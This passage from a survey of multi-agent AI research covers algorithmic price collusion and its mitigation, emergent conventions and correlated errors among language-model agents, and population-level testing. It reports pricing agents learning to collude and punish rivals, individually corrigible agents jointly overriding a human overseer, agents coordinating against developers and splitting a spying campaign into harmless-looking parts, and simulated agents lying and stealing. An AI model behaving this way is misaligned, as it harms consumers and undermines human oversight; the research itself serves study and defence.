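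The faster learning was less reliable. The average profit index was about 0.30, below the 0.40 that Frick gives for two sellers picking prices at random from the permitted range. After 50,000 periods, a forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests. The figure was already 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, so a large part of the 36% can't be due to learned punishment. The clearest evidence of punishment comes from the price paths in the runs where the cut was unprofitable, which show one period of low prices after the cut and then a gradual recovery.

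Another deep-learning method, proximal policy optimisation, reached a profit index above 0.80 in around 5,000 periods, or about seven months if prices change hourly. It did so by charging high prices whatever its rival did. A competitor could easily undercut such a seller, but customers would pay the high price until one did.

Companies could also train their agents in simulation and release them ready to collude. The re-matching test suggests that this would often fail at first, because the agents would face rivals they had not trained with. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) studied what owners would do if each could choose both a pretrained policy and how fast it adapts to the new rival. When the sellers had equal costs, language models, Q-learning and a simpler trial-and-error method each had at least one equilibrium with collusive prices. Collusion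 among Q-learners weakened when the agents had fewer rounds together, and was much weaker when their costs differed. But in the original experiment, where the agents learned together from the start and nobody could choose a different strategy, the profit index was still 0.71 when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's.

Adding sellers reduces the effect but does not remove it. Calvano and colleagues found a profit index of 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. With soft actor-critic agents, the index fell from about 0.30 to 0.25 when a third seller joined. Four of these agents needed about 100,000 periods before punishment made many price cuts unprofitable. In Lee's experiment with language models, four sellers could also settle on high prices very quickly, and Claude usually did so within 15 periods.

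Perhaps the largest gap in Frick's simulation is that no new competitors enter, though high profits tend to attract them. A newcomer, like the stranger in the re-matching test, should disrupt the sellers' existing habit. But if everyone kept learning, the sellers might form a new habit, which took tens of thousands of further periods in the original re-matching experiment.

Human managers may disrupt collusion too. Normann and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with 300 people, two thirds of whom could use the collusive pricing rule that alternates between 4 and 1. Some of these could let the rule set their prices for a whole game, while others received recommendations they could override. Between 45% and 86% used the rule, depending on the game and the version. By the last of five games, prices were lower in both groups than among people with no algorithm, partly because participants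 overrode the rule or undercut rivals who used it. Pricing software has a better chance to collude when the seller leaves it alone, and according to Clark and Ershov, pricing software companies state that a large majority of their customers do so.

### Auctions, trading and changes to the learning rule

The same problem can arise wherever learning agents bid or quote prices. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, cite simulations of advertising auctions and dealer markets. In an auction, bidders collude by keeping their bids low. In a dealer market, a dealer might buy a share at 99 and sell it at 101, earning the difference of 2. If learning dealers stop competing to narrow that gap, investors pay more for every trade.

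Changing the market's rules can reduce collusion. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that bidding agents colluded less when the winner of an advertising auction paid the second-highest bid instead of its own. A winner that raises its bid then pays no more, so it has less reason to keep the bid low. An online marketplace can also give the cheaper seller a more prominent place on the page. In tests by Sivachandran and Paleja, agents trained with this rule had a profit index of 0.07 when they later competed in an ordinary market, compared with 0.88 for agents trained without it.

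Sivachandran and Paleja propose to change the learning rule itself. Their method, CURB, subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward if it prices differently after a rival has cut its price:

$$r' = r - \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\,\pi(a \mid \text{rival cut}) - \pi(a \mid \text{rival did not cut})\,\right|$$

The sum compares the probability of each price $a$ in the two situations, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an agent has two prices and charges the low one 80% of the time after a cut and 10% of the time otherwise. Half the sum is then 0.7. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the agent loses 0.14 per period. It gains only 0.10 when both sellers charge 1.775 instead of 1.473, so it does better if it stops reacting.

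Two agents that never react to each other could still both keep their prices high. CURB therefore also adds invented experiences to each agent's training, in which the agent undercuts a high-priced rival and nothing bad follows. With both the penalty and the invented experiences, and $\lambda$ at 0.2, the profit index fell from 0.88 to 0.003. The penalty alone produced part of this drop, while the invented experiences alone had almost no effect. The method needed a stronger penalty when there were three sellers. It also greatly reduced collusion between agents that used neural networks.

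The design is based on the claim that punishment sustains the high prices, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute. Its success doesn't prove that claim, because the penalty discourages every reaction to a rival's price cut, including reactions that have nothing to do with deterrence. The invented experiences also supply a record of profitable undercutting, which is missing according to the exploration account.

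CURB might have little effect on language models that open with a high price and rarely respond to cuts, since they would hardly ever incur the penalty. It can also penalise ordinary competition. In the experiments, any price below the rival's recent median counted as a cut, so a shop that lowered its price to keep up with a cheaper competitor could lose reward.

Every seller in these tests used the modified rule. A company that expects its software to raise its profits has little reason to adopt the rule, so a marketplace or regulator would probably have to require it. They would also need access to the companies' learning code to check that they complied.

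## Shared conventions and identical mistakes in large groups of agents

Sellers that charge the same price may have learned to follow one another, may run on the same model, or may have exchanged messages. An outsider often can't tell which, and the same problem arises when agents choose the same word, write the same program or make the same mistake. The cause matters because a ban on messages, for example, would not stop copies of one model from making the same choice without any contact.

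### How a word becomes a convention

A convention is a shared way of acting that each member follows because the others do, such as driving on the left. Researchers often study how conventions form with the naming game. Two agents, drawn at random from a group, each choose a word from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they differ, but no agent is rewarded for agreement across the whole group. Each then sees what the other chose, and another random pair plays.

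In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 language-model agents play a game in which they chose from ten letters of the alphabet, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Every agent in a group used the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama. Agents saw their last five games in their prompts but weren't told there that they belonged to a group. With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter by about round 15 (each agent plays once or twice per round on average). Groups of 200 settled on one letter about as fast.

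Memory makes a shared convention possible. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent that had played once repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. If agents always followed that rule, no convention would form. When one agent says Q and the other says M, each switches to the other's letter, so the number of each in the group stays the same.

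Suppose instead that each agent repeats whichever letter most of its last five partners used. If 60% of the group is using Q, the chance that an agent has met mostly Qs is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k} \approx 0.68$$

Once everyone has met five new partners, Q's share is therefore about 68%. It then rises to 81%, 95% and 99.9%. A small initial lead is enough, and one usually arises by chance. If 24 agents choose between two letters at random, they split exactly evenly only 16% of the time.

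### A group preference that no member shows alone

In the experiments, some letters became the convention far more often than others, which would not happen if the letters were interchangeable. The letters that did so most often differed between models. The order of the list can't explain these results, because the program shuffled it for every agent in every game.

Individual preferences partly explain why groups favour some letters over others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, those with empty memories overwhelmingly picked A, and so did the groups. But when they chose from ten letters that didn't include A, Claude and Llama 2 agents with empty memories showed no significant preference, yet groups of these agents still favoured some letters.

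Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the start of such a bias in the two-letter game. Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game and 48.7% in their second, neither of which differs significantly from half. In their third game they chose M 56.3% of the time. Agents that had said M and then Q, and failed both times, went back to M in 85% of cases. Agents that had said Q and then M, and failed both times, went back to Q in only 45%. As a result, more agents say M, so more agents succeed with it and keep using it. The preference depends on an agent's history, so testing agents with no history won't reveal it.

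### Overturning a convention

Once a group settles on a convention, it normally keeps it indefinitely. To test how firmly, Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents that used the other letter in every game. If there were enough of them, the rest of the group switched. Otherwise, both letters stayed in use.

The share of committed agents needed depended on the model and on which letter the group was using. In a Llama 3 group, a single committed agent out of 48 (2%) overturned the weaker convention, while a Llama 2 group took 67%. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker convention with no committed agents. In an earlier laboratory experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

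The two extremes aren't quite comparable, because the Llama 3 groups were twice as large and their agents remembered three games instead of five. The difference between strong and weak conventions within a model is more reliable. It also matters in practice, because someone who can add a few agents to a group may be able to change what the whole group does.

### From two agents to ten thousand

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how these preferences change with group size. They tested four models on eleven pairs of words with some social meaning, such as "her" and "his". An agent that remembers up to five two-word games can have only 1,365 different memories, so they could record how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then simulate thousands of agents without querying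 the model again. They checked that these simulations closely matched groups in which the model itself made the choices.

Interaction could amplify the agents' initial preference, create one in a group whose members started neutral, or reverse one. In one reversal, Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" when they had no memory, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The standard mathematical model of the naming game produces only amplification. A group's choice was also hard to predict from the preferences of single agents. When the options were "her" and "his", all four models started with nearly the same leaning, yet Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

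Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o agents were individually neutral between "White" and "African", but the share of groups that settled on "African" rose with size:

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| **3** | 60% |
| **10** | 72% |
| **100** | 98% |
| **1,000** | 100% |

A slight but consistent bias decides the outcome in a large group, because the few lucky matches that can decide it in a small group cancel out. For example, if each agent independently has a 52% chance of choosing option M, M gets a majority about 58% of the time among 25 agents, 98% among 2,500 and more than 99.99% among 10,000.

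The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about ten thousand, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". A system with 5,000 agents could therefore behave differently from a trial with 50. However, large Llama groups often failed to agree when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

In every group, all agents used the same model and any agent could meet any other, which is seldom true of agents with different owners. Flint and colleagues found that bias grew with group size in the same way when agents also gave short reasons for their choices. Their results come from a word-matching game, so they don't show that a large group of agents would treat people differently depending on which word won.

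### Agreement among up to a thousand agents

Larger groups had the opposite problem in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; revised version in *Science Advances*, 2026). The agents chose between two meaningless options, with no memory, reward or right answer. One at a time, each saw a list of everyone else's choices and chose again.

Let $m$ be the difference between the two options' shares of the group, so that $m = 0$ is an even split and $m = 1$ means that everyone has chosen the first option. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is close to

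$$P(m) = \tfrac12\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

where $\beta$, the majority force, measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet, which tend to line up with one another. If 60% of the group has chosen the first option, $m$ is 0.2. With $\beta = 0.5$, the next agent chooses that option 55% of the time, so the lead tends to shrink. With $\beta = 3$, it does so 77% of the time, and the lead grows. The boundary is at $\beta = 1$.

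Complete agreement requires a stronger pull toward conformity, measured here by $\beta$. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. With $\beta = 2$, a group of 1,000 would have about 18 dissenters at any time. To average fewer than one dissenter, a group of $N$ agents needs $\beta$ to exceed roughly $\tfrac12 \ln N$, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

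For most models, $\beta$ also fell as the list of other agents' choices got longer. The largest group that could readily agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $\beta$ was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The formula fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities. Among these models, all now old, the more capable ones generally followed the majority more strongly.

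This result differs from the naming game's because a naming-game agent sees five of its own games however large the group is, while an agent in this study has to respond to a list that gets longer as the group grows. Group size alone therefore doesn't determine whether agents will agree.

The study provides little evidence about whether agents can work together on a real task. De Marzo himself told Öz that the results show only that "a basic ingredient is in place" (Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*).

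Following the majority can also hold a group in a position that its members would not choose themselves. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added a term $h$ for the agent's own leaning:

$$P(m) = \tfrac12\left[\tanh(\beta(m + h)) + 1\right]$$

With $\beta = 2$ and a leaning of $h = 0.1$, an agent in an evenly split group chooses its favoured option 60% of the time. If 95% of the group has chosen the other option, the agent chooses its favoured one only 4% of the time, and the group stays with the other option. With a stronger leaning of $h = 0.5$, the agent chooses its favoured option 17% of the time against the same majority, which is enough for that option to regain support step by step.

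The team tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs could trap a group in the less favoured position. In one test, 35 stubborn agents joined a group of 50, pulled it to the other side and then left. The group stayed there, although its members had no memory of the stubborn agents. For a question about renewable energy, where the model's leaning was stronger, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The agents saw only counts of opinions, not arguments, so a real discussion might free a trapped group more easily.

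### Telling the causes apart

Suppose ten delivery companies each use an agent to choose one of ten loading bays every morning, and the agents nearly always choose the same bay. They may have learned a convention from past mornings, may share a model that favours that bay, or may be messaging one another.

An investigator should start with each agent alone, with an empty memory and its usual instructions. If an agent chooses bay $i$ with probability $p_i$, two such agents agree by coincidence with probability

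$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

Two agents that choose independently among ten equally likely bays will pick the same one 10% of the time. If they share a model that picks bay 4 in 70% of cases and divides the rest evenly, they will match 50% of the time. Agreement on half of all mornings would then be no evidence of contact between them, while agreement on 95% would need a further explanation.

The investigator can look for a convention by restoring the agents' memories and messages separately. She should record the first choice after each change, before the agents have time to form a new convention. The table shows how much agreement to expect if only one cause is at work.

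| Cause | No memory, no messages | Memory only | Messages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same model, same situation** | High | High | High |
| **Learned convention** | Low | High | Low |
| **Communication** | Low | Low | High |

"Messages" must include anything the agents can all read or write. The sellers had no private channel, but they matched prices through a public list. "Memory" includes notes an agent has saved in a file. If agreement is high in every column, the investigator can change the model or the instructions to find out which matters. Real cases may combine causes, since a convention can start with a message and a shared model can make it easier to learn.

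### Copies in the same situation

Agents behaved alike in several of Anthropic's experiments in August 2026. In one, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch, a separate working copy of the code, the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to each make something impressive, over half built either a program that draws realistic light or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could communicate, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

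According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their context, surrounding software and underlying model, so agents that share all three tend to act alike. This explanation is convincing for the branch name, because the agents had only just started and it is hard to see how else 18 of them could have chosen the same phrase. Running each agent alone would show whether the explanation is correct.

A duplicate name is easy to fix, but other identical choices can stop a system from working. In another experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. The shared model may be only part of the cause. Each agent gained by making more requests and bore little of the harm, as with the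 cars on a crowded road, so a group running different models might have flooded the queue too. Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with such a group.

Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. It still expects them to act more alike than people would in the same situation.

### When ten agents fail as one

Consider ten agents that each fail on 5% of tasks. On average half an agent fails per task, whether their failures are independent or identical. The distribution is very different:

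| | Independent failures | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected number of failures** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **At least one agent fails** | 40% of tasks | 5% of tasks |
| **All ten fail** | about 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 20 |

The last row comes from $0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13}$ on the left and 0.05 on the right. Identical agents get through more tasks without any of them making a mistake, so they may look better in a short trial. But when one makes a mistake, the other nine make the same one, so they can't serve as backups.

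Copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that when at least one of two copies failed on a task, both did so 90% of the time. For two independent agents that each failed on 5% of tasks, the figure would be under 3%. Replacing one copy with a different model consistently weakened the correlation between their failures, and choosing a model from another company didn't weaken it significantly further. But the replacement model was also less capable, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a weaker one.

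Measuring the danger by how often pairs of agents fail together can miss the worst case, in which all the agents fail at once. Suppose three agents each fail half the time. In one system, either all three fail or exactly one does, and these four patterns are equally likely. In another, either none fails or exactly two do, and these four patterns are also equally likely. In both systems, every pair fails together a quarter of the time, just as independent agents would. Yet all three fail together a quarter of the time in the first system and never in the second.

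Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. No method that picks one of the models' answers, whether by vote or by choosing the best model for each question, could therefore have scored above 94.8%. Because only 17 problems are involved, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A few errors in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail at once.

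### Different companies, similar errors

Buying models from several companies reduces shared mistakes only slightly. In a smaller set of 15 models, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and a good model may avoid the obviously bad ones, which leaves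 fewer to choose from.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern among agents in simulated financial markets. The more capable a pair of models was, the more closely their errors matched. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, but with only 21 pairs, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. These studies suggest that errors may become more alike as models improve, and that a customer who wants independent checks should measure how often models fail together instead of counting suppliers.

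### People judged by several systems

Correlated errors matter most to people who depend on a second opinion. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers ranked people independently, only $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a language model chosen at random, about 20% got none. If all the employers used the same model, they would interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get no interview.

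Real employers' hiring decisions affect one another. In a second simulation, each employer had one job to fill. When every employer used the same model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because several employers wanted the same people and those people could choose. Sending out many applications also gave less of an advantage over sending one. The employers did worse, since one model's mistakes affected all of them and the best candidates were less likely to be hired. A shared model can therefore help the applicants it rates highly while leaving others rejected by every employer.

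*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports field data on about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used software from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position compared their play with that of current employees. Applicants the software didn't recommend were unlikely to reach a human recruiter.

Among applicants who tried for ten positions, the software rejected 4% for all ten. It rejected about 42% of applications on average, so if its decisions had been independent at that rate, only about one person in 6,000 would have been rejected for all ten. That comparison is rough because rejection rates varied between positions, but a more careful analysis by Bommasani and colleagues also found that more applicants were rejected for every position than chance would produce. An applicant would need to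 apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

This is partly because some employers used the same model, so a rejection by one guaranteed a rejection by the others. The company also stored applicants' game results for 330 days and reused them, so one poor set of results could count against a person at many employers.

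Some repeated rejections would happen under any sensible system, because some applicants suit few of the jobs they apply for. But every applicant in the data would have passed at least one of the company's models if they had applied everywhere. The researchers also looked at an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, and found that the rate of complete rejection there was very close to what independent decisions would produce. Those applications were fictitious and may have differed less in quality than real ones, which would make independence easier to find. The company's models were not learning agents, but harm still arose because many employers relied on similar judgements.

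### When similarity helps

Whether acting alike helps depends on the task. The two simulated cars in the ambulance experiment blocked the road because they followed different conventions, and a shared one would have cleared it. Agents that can agree on a word without a central controller could likewise agree on a file format or a rule for who yields. Acting alike makes things worse on a congested road or in a job queue, where agents do better if they spread out.

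Agents given identical instructions can sometimes learn to specialise. Anthropic told 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and gave them a forum for coordinating. All had the same instructions, but they built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. Using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. Agents that worked separately on assigned sections of code found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. About half of the group's finds lay outside those sections, and inside them the two methods were about equally efficient. The group's advantage therefore came largely from its freedom to choose where to look. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the separate agents found 9 that the group had missed.

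Dividing up work is harder when the parts depend on one another. In the game-building experiment, agents running on two older models often made conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned them. Agents on most of the newer models avoided this by rarely editing one another's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared a good deal of work and still completed changes at a high rate.

A group can agree quickly without using what its members know. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, and divided the facts so that the ones known to all four favored the wrong option. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, also found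 that a majority could gradually override a better-informed minority, even when the agent in charge of the discussion had initially disagreed with the majority.

Agents may also coordinate when their developers want them to work separately. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models did so during security tests in 2026. He argues that bad behaviour can spread through a group in two ways, from agent to agent or through something in a shared environment that affects every copy at once. Blocking messages would stop only the first. He therefore recommends that a group's monitor use a different model, ideally from a different family. The studies of correlated errors suggest that even this monitor may make some of the same mistakes as the group.

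## Testing and steering a whole population of agents

Safety testers usually examine one agent at a time, but an agent's score depends on which other agents it interacts with. To test a group, testers must choose the partners, the setting and how many times to repeat the test, and each choice can change the result. Steering a group is harder than testing it because the agents adapt to whoever is trying to steer them.

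### When every agent obeys its limit

A property composes if a group has it whenever each member has it. Suppose 50 farms along a river each use an agent to control irrigation. No agent may pump more than 100 litres a minute, and the river can safely lose 3,000. Every agent passes a test of its own limit, but on a dry day they together pump 5,000 litres a minute. A limit of 60 litres would protect the river until ten more farms bought agents and the total rose to 3,600.

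A ban on a single act usually still holds when there are many agents. If no agent ever pumps at night, the group never does either. But safety that depends on a total, a price or a queue also depends on what everyone else is doing.

Harmful work can also be split into parts that each look harmless. Anderson recounts how the hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude, Anthropic's model, to divide a spying campaign into such parts, which other copies of Claude then carried out.

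### Correctable alone, uncorrectable together

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people stop or change it. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) show in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that agents that are corrigible individually may not be corrigible together. In their model, an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. It counts as corrigible if waiting is at least as good for it as either alternative.

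The agent doesn't know the value $u$ of its action. The person does, but makes mistakes, and approves with probability

$$\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{e^{u/\beta}+1}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. If the agent's belief about $u$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is corrigible as long as

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

An agent that is unsure of itself gains from asking a person for advice, but a fairly confident agent expects the person's mistakes to outweigh the benefit of the advice.

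Suppose two agents each control one advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent values its own campaign at 0.48 and the other's at −0.48, with $\sigma = \beta = 1$. Because 0.48 is below the threshold of 0.5, each agent would wait if the other were switched off. But if both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is worth $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$. The table gives each agent's expected payoff, with agent 1's first.

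| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents plan to wait, agent 1 gains a little by launching at once instead (0.41 against 0.39), because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 2 then does better by launching too (0.10 against 0.03). Both override the manager, and this is the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises.

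The problem disappears if the two campaigns together are worth the sum of their separate values. The other campaign then contributes the same amount whatever an agent does, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice, and agents that would wait alone also wait together. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any number of agents, but it can fail if the combined value differs even slightly from the sum. For example, if running both campaigns added a fixed bonus of 0.15 and the other agent acted, an agent that valued its own campaign at 0.4 would compare 0.55 with the threshold of 0.5 and would no longer wait.

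The main results cover two agents with one overseer. The agents choose simultaneously, can't communicate and never revise their beliefs, even though each knows that the other disagrees. Real agents might treat that disagreement as a reason to ask. The incentive in the example is also weak, since an extra reward of 0.1 for waiting would make both agents wait, but a designer who had tested each agent alone would have no reason to add it.

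In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues used a different example, in which two countries' AI systems detect the same cyberthreat. If both systems wait for human approval, each country gets a payoff of 6, and if both act without it, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other country gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria. Each system does better by waiting if it estimates that the chance of the other acting is below two thirds, so whether humans keep control depends on what each system expects the other to do.

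### Tests with strangers

The re-matched pricing agents showed how badly agents can do with partners they didn't train with. Melting Pot, a collection of test games from Google DeepMind, focuses on testing agents with unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced it with about 85 scenarios.

In the procedure that *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes, a developer first trains a group of agents in a game world. Testers then place some of them in the same world with background agents that took no part in the training. The developer's agents outnumber the background agents in "resident" scenarios and are the minority in "visitor" scenarios. Developers don't know in advance how many of their agents will be present. The number matters because one agent that takes too much of a shared resource may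 do little harm, but a group of them can destroy it.

The testers train background agents to behave in particular ways. In the game Clean Up, for example, one background agent cleans only when others do, so it never helps a group that doesn't clean.

The 2023 contest used four game worlds and 51 scenarios that the entrants hadn't seen. The score was the average reward of a team's own agents, scaled so that 1 matched the best earlier method. Eight of the 23 teams in the final scored above 1. The winning team didn't use learning. It wrote separate rules for each world and refined them by watching what went wrong.

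High-scoring teams often left the background agents badly off. In one recording, two agents from the same team eliminated the only background agent and then shared the territory. The organisers had set out to measure cooperation, but the score did not include the background agents' rewards. Averaging scores also hid weaknesses. Of eight teams that Trivedi and colleagues examined closely, the overall winner had the lowest estimated ability in the prisoner's dilemma world. *Beyond the high score* (2025) therefore uses the contest results to build a profile of each entry's abilities.

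A 2024 contest applied the idea to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the contest, in which agents met unfamiliar partners in situations presented as text and had to find opportunities for mutual gain.

### Which arrangements make selfish agents cooperate

Another kind of test keeps the agents the same and changes the rules they play under. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six language models play four social dilemmas, in every combination of players, and told each model to maximise its own points. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0.

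In one arrangement, players could sign a contract. For example, if a lone defector must give the cooperator 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating is better whatever the other player does. In another, players could delegate their move to a mediator. The mediator might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does, so nobody loses by delegating. The models had to propose the contracts and mediators themselves and then vote on them.

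The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defected to 100% if everyone cooperated. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues let models that earned more become more common over 1,000 steps, as might happen if owners kept switching to better performers.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **Single game** | 7% | 2% |
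| **Repeated games, same partner** | 59% | 99% |
| **New partners, with a record of their past play** | 32% | not calculated |
| **New partners, with a fuller record** | 23% | not calculated |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

In theory, the fuller record can sustain cooperation as well as a contract can, but the extra information seems to have reduced cooperation, perhaps because the models handled long histories poorly. A tester who paired agents only with regular partners would therefore have overestimated how well they cooperate with strangers.

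Selection made cooperation rarer in the single game but almost universal under three of the arrangements. That result is encouraging for agents with separate owners, since none of these arrangements depends on the agents being kind. But the games were small and the players knew all the payoffs. Contracts also require someone to enforce payment, and a mediator has to be honest.

### The same town with different models

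A simulated society gives agents more freedom and far more time. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed ten language-model agents in a virtual town for 15 days. More than 120 tools let them talk, trade, write, propose laws and vote, but also steal, punch and burn buildings. They had to maintain their energy or die. The rules banned theft and violence but were not enforced.

Akkil and colleagues, who work for the company Emergence AI, kept the roles and starting conditions the same in five towns and changed only the models:

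| Model | Alive at the end | Crime | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 10 | None | 32 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 10 | Rose throughout | 12 |
| **All four models mixed** | 3 | Rose fast, then levelled off | 15 |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 0, within four days | Rose fast until all had died | 0 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0 | Little | 0 |

The Claude town was orderly, but its agents may have deliberated less than it appears. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. They also told the most confirmed lies, with 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none when the town's accounts showed that it had some. The comparison is a little unfair to Claude, because its town lasted 15 days, while the Grok town, which had four confirmed cases, lasted at most four days.

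In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) examined the published logs of the collapsed Grok town and concluded that its agents seem to have died from lack of energy, not from violence. Some still had credits but had stopped recharging. The agents' failure to maintain themselves may have contributed more to the collapse than their aggression did.

In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 recorded crimes. Crimes made up 0.4% of the Grok agents' actions there, compared with 4.6% in their own town. Claude's share rose from zero to 0.04%. Akkil and colleagues infer that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the other agents around it. The fall for Grok is large enough to take seriously, but Claude's rise is only three actions out of 8,168.

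### Why one run is not enough

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the overall pattern held, but they published figures for only one run of each. Hyland-Wood and colleagues show how much a single run can mislead. They couldn't get the original program, so they built their own version of the town, with ten agents based on a newer Grok model. In three runs under identical rules, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33 and the number of survivors from 2 to 7.

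They then compared two ways of proving crimes that agents had reported. With one, proof depended on witnesses. With the other, the program kept a signed record of every action. Each column below is a pair of runs with the same random seed:

| Crimes | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Witnesses** | 21 | 68 | 46 | 67 | 65 | 267 |
| **Signed record** | 123 | 89 | 13 | 33 | 2 | 260 |

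A researcher who ran only the first pair would conclude that signed records increase crime sixfold, while one who ran only the last would conclude that they almost eliminate it. The total number of crimes is nearly the same with and without signed records. The five runs with signed records average 52 crimes, with a standard deviation of about 52, so the standard error of that average is $52/\sqrt5$, or about 23. Reducing it to 5 would take more than 100 runs.

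Anchor, an agent whose written profile included an instruction to create conflict, committed 90% of the crimes in that study. A group of ten agents that includes one with such a profile is therefore a poor guide to what a hundred ordinary agents would do, even over many repeated runs.

### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

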